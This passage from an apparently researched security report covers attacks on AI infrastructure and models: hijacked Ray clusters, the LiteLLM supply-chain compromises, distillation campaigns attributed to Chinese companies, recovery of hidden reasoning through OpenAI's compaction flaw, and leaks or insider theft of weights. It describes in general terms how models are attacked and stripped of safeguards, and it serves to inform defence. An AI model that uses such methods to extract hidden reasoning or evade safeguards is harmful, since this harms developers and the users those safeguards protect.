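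The attackers, who used the name IronErn440, again mined cryptocurrency, but more carefully. They tried to use no more than about 60% of a machine's processors, so that the owner's work could continue, and they hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's monitoring. They also removed rival miners, since several criminal groups were competing for the same machines. On some clusters they installed a tool for flooding websites with traffic.

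Compromised clusters also searched for new victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the result a self-propagating botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. In the sequence they describe, however, a new victim first contacts the attackers, who then send the main program, a step WannaCry didn't need. If the attackers automated that step, the difference might not matter in practice, and the researchers suspected that much of the campaign ran automatically.

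They based that suspicion on how fast the group recovered. It had stored its programs on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, until GitLab removed them on 5 November. Five days later the group resumed on GitHub, a larger, similar site. GitHub blocked the account on 17 November, but the attackers opened another within two hours, so closing accounts evidently hindered them very little.

Renting the hardware in one cluster of more than a thousand machines would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year. One victim's server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and data. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the archive would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because even one petabyte is more than 4,000 times its compressed size and model weights barely compress. They report that attackers extracted database credentials, but they show only that the attackers had access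 to the archive and to custom models on other machines.

These attacks matter for the theft of weights because some of the intruders already had access to a company's own models. The attackers were criminals using published code, probably no higher than OC2 on RAND's scale. They apparently preferred to use the processors to mine cryptocurrency, which anyone can sell, whereas a small company's specialised model may be hard to sell. This was lucky for the owners, who had no working barrier between the models and the internet.

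Anyscale took about two years to add the promised login. According to AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, Ray has let operators require an access token since version 2.52.0, but they have to turn this on. NIST's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that another organisation registered a flaw in that version. The catalogue's managers had the entry withdrawn in December 2025 because they found no valid vulnerability under Anyscale's own security model and because the entry conflicted with the one from 2023. The 2023 entry, which Anyscale has also disputed, still stands.

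In August 2026 attackers were using a different flaw in Ray, one that nobody seems to have disputed. On 17 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, which federal agencies must fix, and gave them until 20 August, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Ray 2.52.0 had fixed the flaw more than eight months earlier. But agencies first had to find their copies of Ray, which is difficult because it often comes packaged inside a larger AI environment, as Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) points out.

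### Flaws in inference servers

Inference servers are a more direct route to a model's weights because they have to load the weights to answer any request. Researchers have found serious flaws in these servers, but much less evidence that attackers exploit them.

In August 2025 Wiz described three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. One of them leaked internal information through an error message. Combined with the other two, it could let an attacker without an account take control of the server, and from there steal the model or alter its answers. Wiz had told NVIDIA about the flaws in May and published its findings when the company released the fix.

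That November, Oligo reported a different problem, a flaw that programmers had copied from project to project. Meta's software for its Llama models accepted data over a network and unpacked it with a Python tool that can also run commands hidden in the data. Meta fixed the code in 2024 after Oligo reported it. Oligo then found nearly the same code in several other inference servers, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. A note in one of SGLang's files credited vLLM.

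Copied code is harder to fix than a shared package, whose maker can issue one fix for everyone who uses it. If five projects each have their own copy, five teams have to learn about the flaw and change their own version, and a scanner that looks for the original package's name won't find the copies. Oligo found the same mistake in competing products, so an operator could switch inference servers and still have the flaw.

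Neither company reported criminals using these flaws. Criminals may still have used them, since an attacker who copies weights leaves fewer signs than a cryptocurrency miner who takes over the processors. One likely reason for the lack of reported attacks is that inference servers often sit behind other software and are harder to reach from the internet. Another is that criminals had easier targets, since an attacker who can use an open Ray cluster doesn't need to combine three flaws in Triton.

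### The LiteLLM package

An operator who keeps Ray and its inference server off the internet can still let an attacker in by installing an update, as users of LiteLLM did in March 2026. LiteLLM is a free gateway that lets programs call many companies' models in one common way. Developers and businesses use it to switch between providers and to manage their keys and costs in one place, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. An attacker who breaks into the gateway could therefore steal a company's keys for several providers at once.

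LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the company, also known as BerriAI, believes the March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran automatically to look for flaws in its own code. Attackers had tampered with Trivy and collected credentials from projects that used it. The update suggests that the attackers then took over a maintainer's account on PyPI, the site from which programmers download Python packages. They uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The company's source code remained clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

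BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* attributes both attacks to a group called TeamPCP. The evidence includes a boast left on LiteLLM's pages, "teampcp owns BerriAI", which closely matched one from the Trivy attack four days earlier. A boast is easy to imitate, but the stolen credentials also connect the two attacks. BoostSecurity names components from Checkmarx, another company that makes tools for finding security weaknesses, among the further victims.

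The altered versions searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines, and any other secrets in the program's settings. They encrypted what they found and sent it to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own. NHS Digital (2026), the technology arm of England's health service, warned that the second version also ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The secrets stolen from an AI company could easily include keys to the storage where it keeps its model weights.

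A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), the first altered version appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and the second at 10:52. At 11:48, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware because it kept starting copies of itself until their system crashed. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with junk messages and used stolen accounts to close it. PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38.

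Sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, as did its chief executive and chief technology officer in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). NHS Digital and Integrity360 each give times that add up to almost three hours. The longer figure seems more likely, because FutureSearch raised the alarm 69 minutes after the first upload. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check for the altered versions.

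Whether a user was affected depended mostly on how they installed LiteLLM. The altered versions reached people who installed the newest release themselves and people whose other software installed it for them. Some in the second group may not have known they had LiteLLM, because many tools for building AI agents include it. Users were safe if they had "pinned" an older version, meaning they had set their systems to install exactly that version. Users of LiteLLM's cloud service or its official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the gateway with its packages pinned) were also safe.

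Nobody has given a reliable count of victims. The best-known victim, the AI recruiting company Mercor, said it was "one of thousands", according to a headline in The Register. *One open source library, thousands of victims*, an article in The Slop written by an AI newsroom, lists that headline among its sources. Mercor had reason to present itself as one victim among many, and it probably could not have counted the others. The number is plausible for such a popular package, but it is a guess.

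The operation required more organisation than either Ray campaign. TeamPCP had to tamper with one project, sort through what it collected, recognise the credentials that would give it access to another, and prepare a program for that project's users. The operation probably falls between OC2 and OC3. Much of the skill went into the first theft, though. Once the group had the account, it could upload a package as easily as the owner could.

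### More attacks on the same gateway

LiteLLM also had ordinary flaws. One, made public in late April 2026, was in the step where the gateway checks a user's key. An attacker could use it to read the gateway's database and possibly change it. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reported that criminals began exploiting the flaw within days, so a company that updated the gateway once a month would have been too late. Ray's attackers, by comparison, had taken up to twelve weeks to exploit a published flaw. CISA put the LiteLLM flaw on its list in May and later added a second, the one Help Net Security described.

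A project can also avoid some attacks by using fewer packages. On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 packages for JavaScript, another programming language, and two for Python. One of the Python packages was from Mistral AI, whose customers use it to connect their programs to the company's language models. LiteLLM (2026) reported that the attack did not affect it because its programmers had written their own code to connect to Mistral's models instead of using the package.

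In the same reports, the company describes a second compromise of its own package, on 21 October 2026, almost seven months after the first. The malware in version 1.107.0 again stole credentials and could also load tools for controlling the victim's machine remotely. In March, the attackers had bypassed the company's release system, the automated process that builds and publishes each version. LiteLLM then rebuilt that system with stricter checks and began signing its container images so that users could verify where they came from. But in October, the release system itself built, signed and published the malicious version.

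A digital signature shows that a file came from the maker's system and hasn't been changed since, but not whether an attacker controlled that system at the time. The container images that had been safe in March were affected too, because the compromised system published to the container registries as well as to PyPI. Customers with the private enterprise release and anyone still on an earlier version were not affected, but operators who stay on old versions for safety miss fixes for flaws that attackers exploit within days.

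LiteLLM writes that the October attackers had to defeat several independent security controls, which suggests that the repairs made after March at least made an attack harder. The company replaced its signing key two days later and by mid-November had stopped relying on a stored key. Operators can also protect themselves without depending on their suppliers, by allowing a server to contact only a short list of approved addresses. The March malware had to send what it collected to an outside address, so this restriction would probably have stopped it from stealing the server's secrets, even with the malicious package installed.

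## The distillation campaigns attributed to Chinese AI companies

Even if a developer protects its keys, servers and software packages, competitors can copy some of its model's abilities by training their own models on the answers it sells. This is called distillation. American AI companies and officials accuse Chinese rivals of collecting millions of answers for this purpose. The Chinese government replies that distillation is normal practice. Both can be right, because the dispute is mostly about how the companies got the answers.

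### How one model learns from another

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. The student's developer writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher through its API and discards the bad replies. The developer then trains the student on the rest, adjusting its weights until its replies resemble the teacher's. The student has normally learned general language from far more text beforehand, so distillation improves a model that already works. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

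Distillation can use a small number of model answers. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, then used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate and process them. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

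A student can learn from the teacher's reasoning and its judgements about which answers are better, as well as from its finished answers, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Today's leading models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers usually hide these steps from customers. A trace is better training material than an answer because it includes the failed approaches and corrections that the answer leaves out.

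American companies distil models all the time. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models in this way. She added that academics and other outsiders commonly distil the big companies' models for research, and that people largely accept this as legitimate within limits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called distillation "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*

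### What makes a campaign illicit

Legitimate and illicit distillation use the same training step but differ in who collects the answers and under what terms. OpenAI's terms restrict, with some exceptions, the use of its models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a barred company can get access only under a false name or through someone else's account.

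Someone can break one of these rules without breaking the others. A professor in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a reseller breaks the regional rule even if she never trains a model. An American start-up that distils Claude into a rival product breaks the terms of use, even if it is honest about its identity and pays its bills. The Chinese companies allegedly hid their identity, evaded the regional ban and trained competing models.

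Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and a breach of terms is normally a matter between a company and its customer. But American officials argue that large-scale covert extraction amounts to theft of intellectual property. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on that ground, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*.

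### What a copier gets

Distillation copies only the skills that the distiller's prompts draw out, whereas stealing a model's weights captures all of its abilities. The student model may also be worse at using the skills it learns. The distiller needs a model to start from, processors to train it and engineers who know how to do the training. When the teacher's developer releases a better model, the distiller has to collect more answers to keep up, which gives the developer another chance to detect the campaign.

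Distillation lets the copier skip much of the research that produced the skills. Nobody outside the company can easily tell how much the copier gains from this. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the gain probably varies with the skill, the design of the student model and the laboratory's ability to use the data.

A distilled model can lack the teacher's safeguards, as can stolen weights that a thief has retrained. In OpenAI's example, a student model learns to find software flaws from the teacher's help with defensive work, then helps with attacks that the teacher would have refused. Anthropic says this is already a practical concern. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic accuses Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, of extracting cyber skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US centre that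 tests AI models judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Because its weights are open, any skill that Z.AI copied is now available to people who never ran a distillation campaign.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It wrote that three Chinese companies had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and more than 150,000, or less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

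MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming and using other software. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it could use the grades to train another model. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to write versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship.

The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could match. Anthropic writes that a single prompt from these campaigns may look harmless, and that it recognised the campaigns by similar prompts repeated across hundreds of accounts. It identified the companies from IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

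The case against MiniMax seems the strongest. Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic published no logs, and it had another reason to make the accusation, since it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and used the same announcement to argue for them.

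Some of the exchanges may not have supplied training data. American agencies later wrote that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. That is an ordinary use of the product, though it would still have broken the regional ban.

Sixteen million exchanges would cost much less than the $78 million that RAND reported for training GPT-4. At the 2024 prices that Brucato gave for Claude 2, they would cost about $512,000 if each used a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output. Programming sessions often run much longer, so the list price may have been several million dollars.

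### Transfer stations

Chinese customers reach American models through a grey market, which Risky Business, a security news outlet, describes as a chain of suppliers. Some suppliers register or acquire accounts in bulk and provide foreign phone numbers to receive verification messages. Others let customers pay through Chinese payment systems. If a developer asks for identification, middlemen forge it. If the forgery fails, their agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the checks in person.

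Transfer stations are the proxies that carry the requests and hide their origin. They work much like the reverse proxies that sellers of stolen keys use, but they rely largely on accounts that suppliers have registered or bought. Their operators sell access for a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Shared subscriptions probably explain part of the discount, because a reseller who splits a flat monthly fee among many users can charge less than the official per-token price.

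Distillers are only some of the stations' customers. Risky Business also mentions university professors and students. Anthropic found that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Blocking a station therefore cuts off many people who only wanted to use the model, while the distiller can move to another supplier.

Moonshot apparently also used such a network to relay its own customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic's September report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That averages five or six requests per account per day, too few to reach any ordinary usage limit. One request, which Anthropic linked to China's army, was for an analysis of security-camera footage.

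### The agencies' accusation

In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI.

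| Company | Period | Models it was building | Some of the sources listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | R1 and V3 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and K3 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Qwen | Claude models, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | M2 | Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
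| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GLM-5.3, according to Anthropic | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |

The entry for DeepSeek can't be right as it stands. Of the twelve source models it lists, customers could use only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the middle of the year, too late for the agencies' own dates. The list also leaves out o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers in Shanghai were already using in 2024 and an obvious teacher for R1.

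The agencies may have meant later versions, but R1 had only one major update, in May 2025, and that also came before GPT-5. Later versions of V3 are a more plausible match, because DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 later that year. Perhaps the agencies collected evidence of DeepSeek's requests over a longer period and listed all of it under the company's two best-known models. In that case DeepSeek may well have distilled GPT-5, but the list is little evidence of how it made the original R1.

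A different problem with Moonshot's list is that it includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model that Moonshot could learn from without a false account. The claim about Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is at least possible. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, roughly five weeks after Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June, and MiniMax had needed only a day to redirect its requests to a new model.

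The agencies list models and skills for each company but don't publish the requests or account records behind the list. They may have evidence that they can't release without exposing a source. But they also refer to disclosures by the industry, and some of their details, such as MiniMax's 24-hour switch, match what Anthropic reported in February, so they may only be repeating Anthropic on those points.

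The agencies write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that the government could have known about them without directing them. In a programme published in January 2026, China's government encouraged distillation for industrial uses but didn't ask companies to use American models.

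The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of the data. DeepSeek can't have paid much for the answers themselves, since a billion tokens of output would cost $24,000 at Brucato's price. The objection makes more sense if the agencies meant what American companies had spent developing the skills behind the answers, but they give no estimate of that.

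### The replies, and how much distillation explains

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Moonshot had denied in July that distillation explained K3's performance, and it credited original changes to the model's architecture.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use everywhere. It also accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed that they distil Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). That is a fair point about the technique, but it doesn't address the charge of fraud, because an American company usually doesn't need a false account to distil one of China's open-weight models. In talks at Chengdu in July, Chinese officials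 were more accommodating and said they were willing to act in cases of proven theft.

China's Foreign Ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Sources in the Chinese industry made a less sweeping claim to Reuters, that better algorithms and architectures had also contributed. Anthropic's statement that the advances depend "in significant part" on American models also leaves room for other causes.

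The best outside evidence comes from a paper that researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations published in August 2026. They gave several open-weight models 90 questions, along with the first few words of a closed model's reasoning, and examined how each model continued. On some prompts, Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither a DeepSeek model nor Inkling, an American model, showed such similarity to Claude.

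The researchers warned that their results "cannot causally establish distillation". Two models can resemble each other because their developers trained them on similar material, and Claude's answers are widely available online. The DeepSeek result doesn't rule out distillation either, since a student model can learn from a teacher model's final answers without learning its style of reasoning. Still, the results differ among the six Chinese companies, which makes a single explanation hard to accept.

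These doubts may have little effect on policy. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said such beliefs shape how Washington sees the competition "whether fully substantiated or not".

### Three defences and their cost to honest users

The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious accounts, quietly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with one another.

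To find suspicious accounts, they suggest watching for new customers who use their full allowance at once and for subscriptions used far more than one person would use them. An honest start-up with a large job, or a researcher running thousands of test questions, can look the same. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers often exploited them. The people who most need cheap or special access therefore have to do more to prove who they are, while the resellers' agents are paid to get through the checks.

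Altered answers are harder on honest users. The agencies suggest making the reasoning less detailed, taking a different but correct route to the answer, or changing the style, all without telling the account's owner, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. But a customer the company wrongly suspects also gets worse answers and has no way to find out. The agencies want companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, which helps only if the company recognises them. Now that the recommendation is public, any heavy user who gets a poor answer may reasonably wonder whether the company altered it.

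Sharing information is meant to expose campaigns that spread across several providers, each of which sees only part of the activity. Anthropic and OpenAI already share some of what they find. Honest customers risk having one company's mistake about them repeated by the others, and having their account details passed to competitors and the government. SecureWorld points out that the agencies don't specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection the companies would have.

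According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic reported on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by 90 to 99%, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, the system could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million honest ones. Anthropic also bans persistent abusers, caps their use and charges them for blocked requests, so an honest customer mistaken for one would be charged for requests that were never answered.

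The 90 to 99% figure also covers only reasoning, and anyone with an account can still collect the final answers. Later that month, the technology news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their latest models, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately comment.

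### Flaws that exposed hidden reasoning

In July 2026, thousands of accounts tried to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, the part of the output that developers most want to protect. The attempts began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests of one kind. OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July and linked a core group behind it to Moonshot. It was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to the same group, and wrote that the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was already on the market when the attempts peaked, so most of these requests came too late to contribute to it, although Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the campaign helped Moonshot build the model.

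The Tübingen group and its partners had meanwhile found that they could recover hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told the companies, which changed their systems. In August, researchers at Xint, a company that looks for software vulnerabilities, found a method that OpenAI's changes did not block.

The flaw was in compaction, a feature that condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. OpenAI encrypts the condensed version to keep users from reading it, but Xint found a way to recover the model's reasoning from it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint a $6,000 reward, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint published its findings three days later. OpenAI did not describe the fix publicly, though on 30 September it had acknowledged that researchers had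 reported related weaknesses in compaction.

Xint argued that the flaw would have allowed large-scale distillation of OpenAI's best models. It didn't train a model on the material it recovered, so it didn't show how much a student model would have gained. OpenAI has since reported that, in its own tests, automated attackers recovered protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Those tests could only include the kinds of attack that OpenAI had thought of, and Xint found the flaw soon after OpenAI believed it had dealt with a very similar problem.

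### Copying without breaking in

Even in the July campaign, the operators worked by sending requests to a public service, trying to get more out of it than OpenAI meant to sell. OpenAI found that nobody had broken its encryption, breached a database or read stored conversations.

A company that wanted a foreign competitor's technical secrets once needed a spy on the staff or hackers in the network, and probably a government to supply them. CNAS still lists industrial espionage as a separate way for China to catch up. A distiller instead needs a budget, accounts, which the grey market sells, and engineers who can write prompts and train models, whom an AI company already employs. Distillers don't fit well into RAND's attacker classes, because a campaign can cost as much as an OC3 or OC4 operation without anyone having to find a vulnerability.

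Researchers had also published the technique long before, so it needed no time to spread from specialists to others. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, and the Shanghai researchers had trained a model on its answers by the end of the year. The remaining barriers are the cost of training a good student model and the developer's ability to recognise a distiller among its customers. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from networks it considered malicious. It can afford to refuse some customers, but to earn money from Claude it has to send the model's answers to people it doesn't know.

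## Leaked weights and theft by insiders

A distiller gets only a model's answers, but employees, outside researchers and some customers get much more, including technical documents and sometimes the weights, because the developer needs their work or money. Any of them can pass on what they have without breaking into anything. Somebody has leaked a model's weights this way at least twice.

### LLaMA and the Mistral model

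RAND's 2024 report cites both cases. The first was LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, and only for non-commercial use. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Anyone with a copy of the weights, or a friend who had one, could have leaked them without any hacking skill. Meta asked some websites to remove the files, but the leaker had posted them as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers, so there was no single copy to delete. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak therefore probably harmed Meta less than the same leak would harm a company that sells access to a closed model.

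The second model belonged to Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral's closed models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify where a file came from but can't prevent a leak. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral and didn't demand the file's removal.

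As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, RAND's second-lowest security level, SL2, requires a company to keep its weights on servers and off local devices such as laptops. Meta and Mistral could impose that rule on their own staff, but once they had sent the files out, they had to rely on every recipient to be as careful.

The risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a file, and that they act independently. With 1,000 recipients, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

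1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A developer can choose people carefully and still expect a leak if it chooses enough of them.

### The record of confirmed theft

Both of these cases were leaks, in which someone passed on weights that the developer had shared with them. In a theft, someone takes weights that the developer never gave them. Strangers end up with a copy either way, but the leaks are poor evidence of how well a developer guards a closed model, because Meta and Mistral had agreed to send these files outside the company.

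The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI risks by a large group of experts, found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have come to light since. American officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of copying models through distillation, not of taking weights. The criminals who broke into Ray clusters could access some companies' own models, but Oligo did not show that they copied them.

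The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. A company whose weights have been copied still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it may prefer not to tell its customers, and a state that had stolen a model would be unlikely to announce it. The best documented insider theft of AI technology, at Google, apparently involved no weights.

### The case against Linwei Ding

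Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on technology for its AI data centres. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described how Google builds and runs the machines that train its models. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) lists designs for Google's own AI chips, systems built from graphics processors, custom networking hardware, and software that makes thousands of chips work together.

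Prosecutors measured the theft in several ways. They first cited more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. At the trial, they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. These figures don't conflict, but they make it hard to say how much of the material was valuable.

Around June 2022, within weeks of the first upload, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from that November that mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company.

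Google didn't catch the uploads as they happened, partly because Ding had converted the material into other file types on his work laptop, according to the original indictment. In early December 2023, Google noticed a new upload he had made from China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google, and he signed a statement that he had deleted what he had taken.

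He resigned on 26 December. A few days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google didn't search his past network activity until then, so it found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one. He had also downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving, so the interview with the investigator evidently hadn't deterred him. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern had used his badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China.

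In March 2024 prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A second indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, for which prosecutors must show that the accused knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyers told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after deliberating for three hours.

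On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions, which were half of that verdict, for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The timing probably hurt the prosecution. The judge was considering what Ding had in mind while he was copying the files, from May 2022 to April 2023, and Ding did not apply to a Chinese government programme that recruits technical talent until late 2023.

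On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard range for the sentence was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient. Ding also has to pay Google's costs of nearly $190,000 and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today gives $25,000.

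At the sentencing, Chhabria called the crime a "systematic, brazen effort", but in his August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Perhaps he meant that Ding copied files steadily for a year and then did very little with them.

Ding has appealed, but in October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five sanctioned Chinese entities. The case is good evidence that one employee can collect a great deal of a leading company's technical knowledge over a year, but much weaker evidence that anyone in China gained from the theft, since a start-up with Google's chip designs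 still needs a factory to make the chips and money to pay for them.

### When an employee joins a rival

Ding wanted to run his own company. Other engineers leave for a competitor, and their old and new employers may then disagree about what the engineers took.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly before he resigned. A month later it also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs. The ruling didn't settle what the engineer had taken, which was the subject of the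 separate suit, and xAI's claims about both him and OpenAI are still allegations.

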